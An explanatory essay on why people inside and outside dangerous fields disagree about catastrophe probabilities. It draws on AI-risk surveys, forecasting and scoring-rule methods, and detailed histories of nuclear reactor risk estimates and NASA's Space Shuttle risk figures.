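# Why insiders and outsiders disagree about the probability of catastrophe

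## Who the insiders and outsiders are, and how rare catastrophes get probabilities

People who work in a dangerous field and people who judge it from outside often disagree about how likely its worst outcome is, sometimes by a factor of ten or a hundred. They have disagreed about nuclear reactors, spacecraft, mortgage finance, laboratory pathogens and the climate. The disagreement matters because someone has to choose a probability to act on, usually long before anyone knows the outcome.

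Artificial intelligence (AI) is a current example. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gave the experts' figure for an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The estimates answer slightly different questions. Irving's has no date, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But a catastrophe need not kill everyone, so the experts' figure for extinction alone would presumably be even lower. Both estimates come from people who could fairly be called experts, which is a first sign that "insider" and "outsider" are too coarse as categories.

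### Five groups behind two words

Operators build, run or sell the risky thing, as reactor engineers, mortgage bankers and AI developers do. Risk specialists, such as reactor safety analysts and AI safety researchers, study the danger itself. Both are insiders, but they can see the same field very differently. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience and asked whether catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety researchers' average comes from very few people, probably seven, since every figure Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came through one fellowship programme.

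A similar split appeared well before today's systems existed. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a 2012–2013 survey about the long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence. Two groups of mainly theoretical researchers put the probability of existential catastrophe at 18% and 24%, while two technical groups put it at 6% and 8%.

Neither survey can show who is right, but there is some reason to expect operators and risk specialists to err in opposite directions. An operator sees the system work nearly every day and can take a near miss as proof that the safeguards hold. A risk specialist studies the ways it could fail and may forget how many of them would never end in catastrophe. If so, the average estimate among insiders would depend mostly on how many of each group were surveyed. This is a tendency at most. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic,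 counts as an operator, yet the Forecasting Research Institute cites a 25% estimate from him, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

Scientists from adjacent fields fall between insiders and outsiders. Among the 1,011 scientists and engineers in *Politics and scientific expertise*, life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their discipline, those who worked in universities or in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private laboratories.

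Generalist forecasters are further out. They make probability forecasts on many subjects without specialising in any. A superforecaster is a generalist forecaster with a measured record of high accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years. It is unclear how far such a record carries over to catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. Generalist forecasters now include AI systems, which equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Alexander adds that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on less ordinary questions.

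The last group, the public, is not always the most worried. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, summarises surveys in which ordinary people saw more danger than most radiation experts did in nuclear power and nuclear waste, but less in medical x-rays and natural radon gas. Slovic cautions that knowledge doesn't fully explain these differences, because trust in a technology's managers and a sense of its personal benefits also affect how risky it seems.

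### Three ways to estimate a rare event

The simplest method is to count. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases, and estimating from it is called taking the outside view. Estimating from the workings of the particular case is called taking the inside view. (The terms describe methods, so an insider can perfectly well take the outside view.)

Estimating a probability by counting past cases requires someone to decide which cases are comparable. For the worst catastrophes, the count is also often zero, which does not make the probability zero. If an event has an annual chance p, the chance of n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 80 years, that chance stays above 5% for any p up to about 3.7%, so 80 years without a disaster are weak evidence against a risk of, say, 2% a year. The records may also be poor. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open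 Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report worries from a workshop of 22 experts that AI developers publicise successes more than failures, and that it is hard to tell how far an AI was responsible for an incident.

When a catastrophe has never happened but the component failures that could cause it are common enough to count, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of those failures into the probability of an accident. The approach gained prominence during the Apollo space programme, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), and the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of its two main tools, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. A fault tree starts from the unwanted result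 and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Engineers multiply the probabilities when several things must all fail, and add them when any one failure would be enough, as long as the probabilities are small.

Multiplying individual failure probabilities gives the right joint probability only if the failures are independent. If they are, two backup pumps that each fail once in 100 demands will both fail once in 10,000. But if a flood also disables both pumps once in 1,000 demands, the joint failure rate rises to about 11 in 10,000, eleven times as high. A model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be dependent, and Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume none are. The method also requires a list of failure modes in advance, which is hard to produce for a general-purpose AI system working in open-ended surroundings.

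There is a deeper trouble with very small calculated probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the chance of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The total probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. One in a thousand is not a harsh guess for the chance of a flaw, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between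 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received top-tier scrutiny.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at a particle collider. On this reasoning, a listener learns very little from the exponent beyond how confident Mangano is in the physics. A second, independent argument for safety would help more than an even smaller probability. The correction barely changes moderate estimates, though. It might move 10% to 10.001%, so it matters far more for an operator's estimate of one in a million than for a safety researcher's estimate of one in ten.

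When there are few past cases to count and no reliable model, the remaining option is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* discusses its known difficulties, which include overconfidence and the choice of experts. The choice of experts seems to me harder to fix, because the groups described above already disagree so widely.

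Experts also can't practice predicting catastrophes that happen once or never. Grawitch observes in *Why Expert Predictions So Often Fail* that expert intuition works where patterns recur and feedback arrives quickly, as they do for a veteran firefighter. The three methods also depend on each other. A fault tree needs base rates for its components, and where those are missing the analyst asks an expert, so a figure with two decimal places may rest on somebody's guess.

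### Scoring forecasts, and why one quiet period settles little

In principle a track record could decide between forecasters. The first thing to look for is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: events given 10% should happen about one time in ten. Calibration alone is a low bar, because a forecaster who repeats the base rate every time can meet it while telling nobody which cases are dangerous. Scoring rules reward calibration and informativeness together. For a forecast p, and an outcome x that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the two standard rules are

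Brier score = (p − x)²

Logarithmic score = −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Lower scores are better in both.

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that only an honest forecast gets the best expected score (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope is 2(p − q), so the minimum is at p = q. The same calculation works for the logarithmic score. Plain distance, |p − x|, is not proper. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), which is smallest at p = 0 for any q below one half, so forecasters would get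 the best expected score by reporting a probability of zero for every rare catastrophe.

The choice between the two proper rules matters for rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that the Brier score responds to absolute differences between forecasts and the logarithmic score to relative ones. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 3%. On the logarithmic score, the forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

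Now let one forecaster say 3% and another 0.3% for the same period.

| Outcome | Brier score, 3% | Brier score, 0.3% | Log score, 3% | Log score, 0.3% | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 0.0009 | 0.000009 | 0.030 | 0.003 | 1.03 to 1 for 0.3% |
| Event | 0.941 | 0.994 | 3.51 | 5.81 | 10 to 1 for 3% |

The last column compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to what happened. The lower forecast gave a quiet period a probability of 0.997 and the higher one gave it 0.97, a ratio of about 1.03. These ratios multiply across independent periods, so it takes 84 quiet periods to reach odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the lower forecast. A single event gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the higher one. The 84 periods last 84 years if the forecasts are for a year, and 8,400 years if they are for a century. Even if 0.3% is exactly right, there is a 22% chance of at least one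 event in that time, which would be evidence for the wrong forecast.

Waiting for a disaster and then asking who predicted it doesn't solve this problem, because it can favor forecasters who always overestimate the risk. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a well-informed forecaster and an "extremist" whose forecasts were always far too high. Over all 10,000 observations, the extremist's average error was 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the well-informed forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35. A list of famous disasters has the same flaw because it leaves out the false alarms.

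### Four explanations and what each predicts

Selection effects are differences that arise from who joins each group, who stays in it and who answers surveys for it. Worried people may become risk specialists, relaxed people may become operators, and operators who grow alarmed may leave. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how large these effects might be. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. Self-selection accounts for only part of that difference, because the wording, answer format and date also differed. If selection explains the gap between insiders and outsiders, most of the gap should already exist when people enter the field,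 and it should shrink when researchers sample a whole profession and get nearly everyone to answer.

If incentives explain the disagreement, people's estimates depend on what they stand to gain or lose. An operator who gives a high number may lose sales or a licence, while a risk specialist who does so may gain funding and attention. Estimates should then shift when people change employers, even if their knowledge stays the same, and people should give different estimates in private or after leaving than they gave in public while employed. The differences by employer in the nuclear survey fit this prediction, but selection could explain them equally well, because people choose where to work.

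Tacit knowledge is what people learn by working in a field but cannot fully put into words or pass on. If it explains the gap between insiders' and outsiders' estimates, insiders should be more accurate than outsiders on questions in their own field that have since resolved, and the people closest to the hardware should be more accurate than their managers. Exchanging written arguments should also do little to narrow the gap, though that alone would be weak evidence, since stubbornness would have the same effect.

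A framing effect is a change in the answer caused by the wording or format of the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many published estimates of AI "doom" give no timeframe, and that the word means extinction to some people and permanent disempowerment to others. The reported figure also depends on which summary statistic is used. The AI researchers' answers to the 2023 question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If framing accounts for much of the gap between the groups, the gap should narrow when both answer the same question with the same deadline and format, and rewording the question should change one person's answer by about as much as the groups differ.

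## Nuclear reactor accidents

In 1975 American engineers published an estimate of the probability of a core melt, an accident in which a reactor loses its cooling and the fuel overheats and melts. Reactor fuel has since melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, so anyone can now compare the insiders' estimate with several decades of records.

In the 1950s and 1960s, insiders disagreed among themselves about the probability of a major accident. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that in 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and estimated the probability of a major accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). In the 1960s a contractor working from sparse operating data could show only that the rate was no higher than 1 in 500. A second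 attempt, which relied partly on judgment, produced figures from 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻¹⁶, and the regulatory staff decided the estimates were useless.

Reactor manufacturers and risk specialists also disagreed about the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed. General Electric put it at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while specialists in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The specialists already knew of a West German reactor where a single defect had disabled the shutdown relays. All four American manufacturers maintained that such a failure was not credible. In February 1983, automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at a Westinghouse-designed reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey, and the operators had to shut it down by hand.

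### How the Reactor Safety Study reached 1 in 20,000

The Atomic Energy Commission needed a better number because its studies of consequences were frightening people. The 1957 study had described an accident that killed 3,400, and an unpublished update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000. In 1972 the commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to estimate probabilities as well. Sixty people worked on the project over three years. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400. (The new regulator had replaced the old commission that January.)

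Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees together. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, gives a miniature event tree. A pipe breaks, the reactor shuts itself down, either of two pumps replaces the lost water, and another system carries off the heat that the fuel goes on producing. To put invented numbers on it, let the pipe break once in 1,000 reactor-years, each pump fail once in 100 demands, and the heat-removal system fail once in 1,000. Then

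- pipe break and no heat removal: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1 million
- pipe break and both pumps lost: 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

and the total for this tree is about 1.1 in a million per reactor-year. The fault trees supply the failure rates of the pumps and other systems, from data on valves, switches, maintenance mistakes and operator errors. The team traced thousands of such paths and added up those that ended in a melted core. The sum was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980.

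As late as May 1973, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a melt with serious health effects, and they approved the full study partly because of it. The study's 1974 draft put the probability of a melt at 1 in 17,000, according to Wellock, which was far worse than the insiders had expected. Their own careful analysis had moved their number toward the critics' view by a factor of about 60. It also found that small leaks, human error and single causes that disable several systems at once mattered more than the large pipe break that designers had planned for.

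Most readers saw only the executive summary, which presented the result as good news. It gave 100 reactors a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing an accident with 1,000 or more deaths, the same as the chance of a meteorite striking a population centre. This comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. The summary also stated that an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year would cause 170 additional cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total.

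### The critics, the Lewis committee and Three Mile Island

The first organised attack came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the nuclear industry, and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* (Gruss, 1974) reports their charge that the risk of a reactor accident in the early 1980s was more than 400 times what the draft predicted. If they meant the frequency of core melts, they were predicting about one per 42 reactor-years, or more than two a year among 100 reactors, and were wrong by far more than Rasmussen was. If "risk" included the death toll, their claim is harder to check against the accident record.

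Their criticisms of the method have held up better. The group's chairman, James MacKenzie, said that the same techniques had failed to predict accidents in aerospace. David Inglis, a physicist who worked on the critique, blamed authors "whose bread and butter comes from the nuclear enterprise". The Union of Concerned Scientists published a book-length review, *The risks of nuclear power reactors*, in 1977. In a later critique of the industry's risk studies, it objected that analysts assumed that ageing does no damage and that pressure vessels never fail, although embrittlement had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. Rasmussen's team had considered vessel failure but judged it too unlikely to affect the total.

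In 1977 the regulator asked Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, to lead a review by a group of past critics, past defenders and newcomers. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the study honest and its method sound. They could not say whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were sure that the stated error bounds were far too narrow. Lewis repeated this on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and added that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

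Some of the errors made reactors look too dangerous. The team had adopted regulators' cautious assumptions in many places, and it gave no credit for improvisation by operators, which had helped during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Other errors made reactors look too safe, and the most important was the treatment of failures with a common cause. Lacking data, Rasmussen's team calculated the probability of joint failure if the failures were fully independent and if they always happened together, then took the geometric mean of the two. For two pumps that each fail once in 100 demands, the chance that both fail is then √(1/10,000 × 1/100) = 1 in 1,000. The calculation uses no other information about the pumps. Lewis and colleagues called the method incorrect, and they were unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the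 risk as the study claimed.

One member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, went further in a footnote, doubting that the method could establish with high confidence that the melt rate was well below the limit set by experience. At the time, the largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a melt. That record could rule out, at the usual 5% level, only rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The estimate of 1 in 20,000 was 200 times lower, and that difference depended on the model.

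Lewis and colleagues observed that most people able to check the study worked in the reactor industry, "where there were surely some inhibitions". This concern about incentives fits with studies linking scientists' risk judgments to their employers. The reviewers also examined a memo in which a member of the study team, E. Gilbert, described two ways to handle quality control, one of which was to collect only reassuring evidence. Gilbert recommended the other. The reviewers rejected the Union of Concerned Scientists' charge of dishonesty but strongly disapproved of the team's having considered the first option at all. Von Hippel dissociated himself from that part of the report.

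EPRI, the research institute of the American electric utilities, responded to the Lewis report with its own study. It agreed that the Reactor Safety Study's error bars were too small, by a factor of 13, but concluded that the results were most likely 12 times too pessimistic and at worst less than 4 times too optimistic. If the factor of 12 applies to core melts, the best estimate would be about 1 in 240,000 per reactor per year.

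On 18 January 1979, the regulator's commissioners withdrew their support for the study's executive summary and said that they no longer considered the study's figure for overall accident risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). In the same statement, which their chairman, Hendrie, sent to Congress, they still supported wider use of the method.

Two months later, on 28 March, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open. Operators misread the leak and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historical note *The Reactor Safety Study* credits the accident with saving the study's reputation, because more than three years earlier Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks and operator error were major contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the regulator's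 research nor its rules adequately reflected this warning.

### Checking the estimate against history

By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000 that implies an expected 0.7 core-melt accidents, and there had been three. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, the number of them follows a Poisson distribution. With λ for the expected number,

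P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

For λ = 0.725 this is about 4%. So the record counts against the study's estimate, though not decisively, and counts much more strongly against the lower figures that other insiders preferred. An average of about 420 reactors have run each year since 2011 without another meltdown, bringing the total to about 21,000 reactor-years by the end of 2026.

| Melt rate per reactor-year | Expected by 2011 | Chance of 3 or more | Expected by end of 2026 | Chance of 3 or more |
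|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (older insider view) | 0.01 | 1 in 2 million | 0.02 | 1 in 660,000 |
| 1 in 240,000 (implied by EPRI) | 0.06 | 0.004% | 0.09 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 0.73 | 4% | 1.05 | 9% |
| 1 in 4,000 (five times the study's rate) | 3.6 | 70% | 5.3 | 89% |

The last row is included because notes to the study's charts put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at about a factor of five either way. If the same factor applies to core melts, the observed rate up to 2011, about 1 in 4,800, falls just inside the range. But stopping the count in 2011 is unfair to the study, because an accident prompted people to do the calculation. The record up to Fukushima favours 1 in 4,000 over 1 in 20,000 by about 7 to 1. Including the years since, which have had no core melts, reduces that to about 2 to 1.

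The industry replies that the three accidents don't belong in one count. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, while Chernobyl was a Soviet graphite-moderated design that no Western regulator would have licensed. If reactors of the American type account for three-quarters of the experience up to 2011, the expected number of core melts is 0.54, the actual number is two, and the chance of two or more is about 10%. For the United States alone, one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years is unremarkable, since the chance of at least one is about 22%. The reply is reasonable up to a point, but each narrower comparison leaves less evidence, and people chose these exclusions after they knew where the accidents had happened. Fukushima is also hard to exclude because its reactors were General Electric designs.

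Three reactor cores melted at Fukushima, but these were not independent events, because one tsunami disabled all three reactors. Counting reactors instead of accidents would make the record look much worse. Rose and Sweeting discuss this problem of same-site accidents in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*. In a companion article, they estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years and warned that more than one could occur within a decade (Rose and Sweeting, 2016). None occurred in that decade, but the chance of that was about 30% at their estimated rate, so it is only weak evidence against their estimate.

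Rose and Sweeting also found little or no sign that operators learn from accidents. The Reactor Safety Study had predicted that technologies would become safer with experience, and for that reason did not multiply its estimate by the 1,000 reactors once planned for the year 2000. The evidence is mixed, however. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette and colleagues, 2012) counts 3.6 civil nuclear incidents a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and slightly more than 2 a year afterwards. The decline suggests learning, but all such counts depend on which events the compiler includes. Rose and Sweeting had to use data compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents.

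Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) measured accidents by cost. Their paper, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, gave even odds of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years and one at least as costly as Fukushima within 50. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, a summary of the same kind of analysis from Scientists for Global Responsibility, puts the average loss at $1.5 billion a year, with a standard error of $8 billion, if no accident can cost more than Fukushima. If an accident ten times as costly is possible, the average rises to $5.5 billion. The estimate depends heavily on the largest accident the analyst considers possible, and the data provide the least evidence about accidents of that size.

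Official targets today lie on either side of Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000. The American regulator uses 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as its benchmark for core damage, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers recommend the same ceiling for existing plants and 1 in 100,000 for new ones. Manufacturers' estimates are much lower. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, cites one core-damage event in 1.6 million reactor-years for Areva's EPR and about one in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. No fleet will run long enough this century to test those figures, and for risks this small, the chance of a flaw in the calculation probably matters more than the calculated risk.

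### Operators and regulators scoring the same events

Manufacturers' low numbers might simply reflect better reactors. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, made a more direct comparison between the regulator's and the industry's estimates of how close past events came to a meltdown. For the ten most serious American events of 1969–1979, the industry's figure averaged 11.8% of the regulator's. For ten serious safety violations since 2000, it averaged 12.7%, and Lochbaum concluded that the gap had barely narrowed.

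The first average is misleading because it includes Three Mile Island, where both sides put the probability at 100% since the core did melt. Without it, the other nine average about 2%, which narrows the gap from a factor of about 50 to about 8. The events were also listed because the regulator's estimates for them were high, so some of those estimates would look exaggerated next to anyone else's. Even so, the industry's estimate was never higher than the regulator's. Both sides know the plants and use the same kind of trees, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to knowledge. Incentives are the more obvious explanation, since a plant's owner gains from a milder rating.

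### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea, and its operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a tsunami of about 5.7 metres. In 2002 a Japanese government earthquake panel had concluded that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off the coast. TEPCO's engineers calculated in 2008 that such an earthquake could send a wave of about 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the method further and did not build defences against a wave that size. TEPCO did not give the regulator the figure until 7 March 2011. Four days later a wave of roughly 14 to 15 metres flooded the site and knocked out nearly all its power.

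Geologists had similar concerns, based on different evidence. The Jogan earthquake of 869 had sent a tsunami deep into the plains north of the plant. Researchers had found the sand it left behind, along with older layers that suggested such waves came roughly once in a thousand years. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura pressed this concern with a government panel reviewing the plant's safety, but the panel accepted TEPCO's assumptions.

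An outside view would have been enough to cause alarm here. If a wave that comes once in a thousand years would melt a core, the annual probability of a melt from that wave alone is 20 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for all causes combined. An estimate that omits the wave is far too low, however carefully analysts model the pumps and valves.

Japan's parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. In TEPCO's defence, its calculations for a Jogan-type earthquake gave about 9 metres, below the level of the main site, and the 2011 earthquake was much larger than either scenario assumed. Japan's Supreme Court finalised the acquittal of two former executives in 2025, after lower courts had found the 15.7-metre estimate too unreliable to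 have obliged them to shut the plant. But TEPCO didn't need to be certain of a flood to move its backup generators uphill. The people with the most alarming estimate worked for TEPCO, so the failure was in passing knowledge from engineers to managers and on to the regulator.

### Were outsiders wrong about consequences and insiders about frequency?

In his best-known comparison, published in 1987, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, both ranked nuclear power first. Experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth, below bicycles and swimming. There were only 15 experts, and they were not reactor operators.

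Experts and laypeople were partly answering different questions. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity causes a year. Laypeople also gave nuclear power a very low figure when Slovic and colleagues asked them to estimate deaths in an average year, but they worried about a bad year. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were particularly disastrous, while the largest toll in the Reactor Safety Study was 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion.

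The experts were closer to right about early deaths. In the short term, radiation killed about 30 people at Chernobyl and nobody at Three Mile Island or Fukushima. Later deaths are much harder to count. A group of United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual cancer deaths among the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl, and other estimates that cover more of Europe are in the tens of thousands. At Fukushima, the evacuation and its aftermath contributed to more than 2,000 deaths. Neither the experts nor the public had been arguing about this kind of harm.

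The insiders' estimates of cost were worse. The Reactor Safety Study put the maximum damage outside the plant at $14 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and clean-up at Fukushima would cost about 13.5 trillion yen, very roughly $28 billion in 1975 prices, excluding work on the reactors themselves. The two totals don't cover quite the same costs, but an accident that the study would have treated as less likely than one in a billion per reactor-year happened within 36 years. The public overestimated how many people a reactor accident would kill quickly, while the insiders probably underestimated how often one would happen and clearly underestimated how much it could cost.

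## The Space Shuttle

NASA flew its Space Shuttles 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two of them. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven astronauts on board.

In the reactor dispute, manufacturers, regulators and outside critics each had their own numbers, but the widest gap over the Shuttle was inside NASA. After the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission led by William Rogers, asked NASA's staff and contractors how likely a flight was to end in disaster. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), gives the working engineers' answer as roughly 1 in 100 and management's as 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at management's rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle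 every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Managers and engineers were both operators, and they had access to much the same test results and flight records. Different data is therefore a poor explanation for the factor of 1,000 between their risk estimates.

### How each side reached its number

To show management's view of the boosters, Feynman quoted a NASA safety analysis of February 1985, which argued that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, more or less answered that question at a congressional hearing in March 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, Silveira called one failure in 100,000 a "design objective" that NASA reached by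 engineering judgment, not calculation. He added that NASA had built the boosters to that level, which means that NASA had set a target and then used it as an estimate.

The higher figures came mostly from counting past failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's two boosters, and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Some of the failures were due to early problems with new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket. Special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Since each Shuttle had two boosters, even a rate of 1 in 100 per booster means about 1 in 50 per flight.

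Feynman made a rougher calculation for the three main engines. They had run for a total of about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Allowing for three engines, and for failures that the crew could survive, he saw no reason to put the risk from unknown faults below 1 in 500 per flight. Known but unsolved faults added to that risk.

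The people Feynman asked about the engines gave very different estimates of the chance of failure. An independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100, and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000, which is nearer to management's 1 in 100,000 than to Marshall's figure. Rocketdyne's engineers had a motive for optimism because the company sold the engines, but they may also have been right. No main engine destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. The chance of such a record was 99% at Rocketdyne's rate, 64% at Marshall's and only 7% at the consultant's upper figure, so if anything it is evidence against the consultant's estimate.

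### The estimates made before Challenger

Feynman collected his figures after the accident, which may have made the engineers more pessimistic. Estimates from before 1986 don't have this problem. Some exist because NASA planned to launch plutonium-powered space probes from the Shuttle, and the White House wanted to know the chance of a nuclear accident.

Jones describes three such studies in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The first found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA set this figure aside and "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. In 1983 the Air Force commissioned a quantitative study of the booster by the risk analysts Colglazier and Weatherwax. The Air Force objected to the "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction", and put the failure rate at around 1 in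 100, based on the boosters' track record. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

A federal panel on nuclear safety in space, with members from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000. Three professional risk analysts had calculated that figure from the record of 1,903 solid-rocket launches. The panel raised the difference between its figure and NASA's with the agency several times. Its Pentagon member, Colonel John Joyce, testified that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" far enough to match NASA's number. The two sides were apparently still arguing when Challenger was destroyed.

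Silveira replied that the analysts had ignored advances in rocket design and the extra safety margins in rockets built to carry people. That is a fair objection to any base rate. But claiming that the new boosters were 1,000 times safer than the old ones requires strong evidence, and NASA had only 24 successful flights. At the usual 5% significance level, those flights ruled out only loss rates above about 1 in 8.

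NASA had a reason to distrust risk analysts. Silveira told the hearing that similar estimates for the Apollo Moon programme were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study". Jones reports that one estimate put the chance of success below 5%, and that NASA's administrator feared such numbers could do "irreparable harm". Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon and brought them all home. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) also trace NASA's dislike of quantitative risk analysis to those Apollo estimates.

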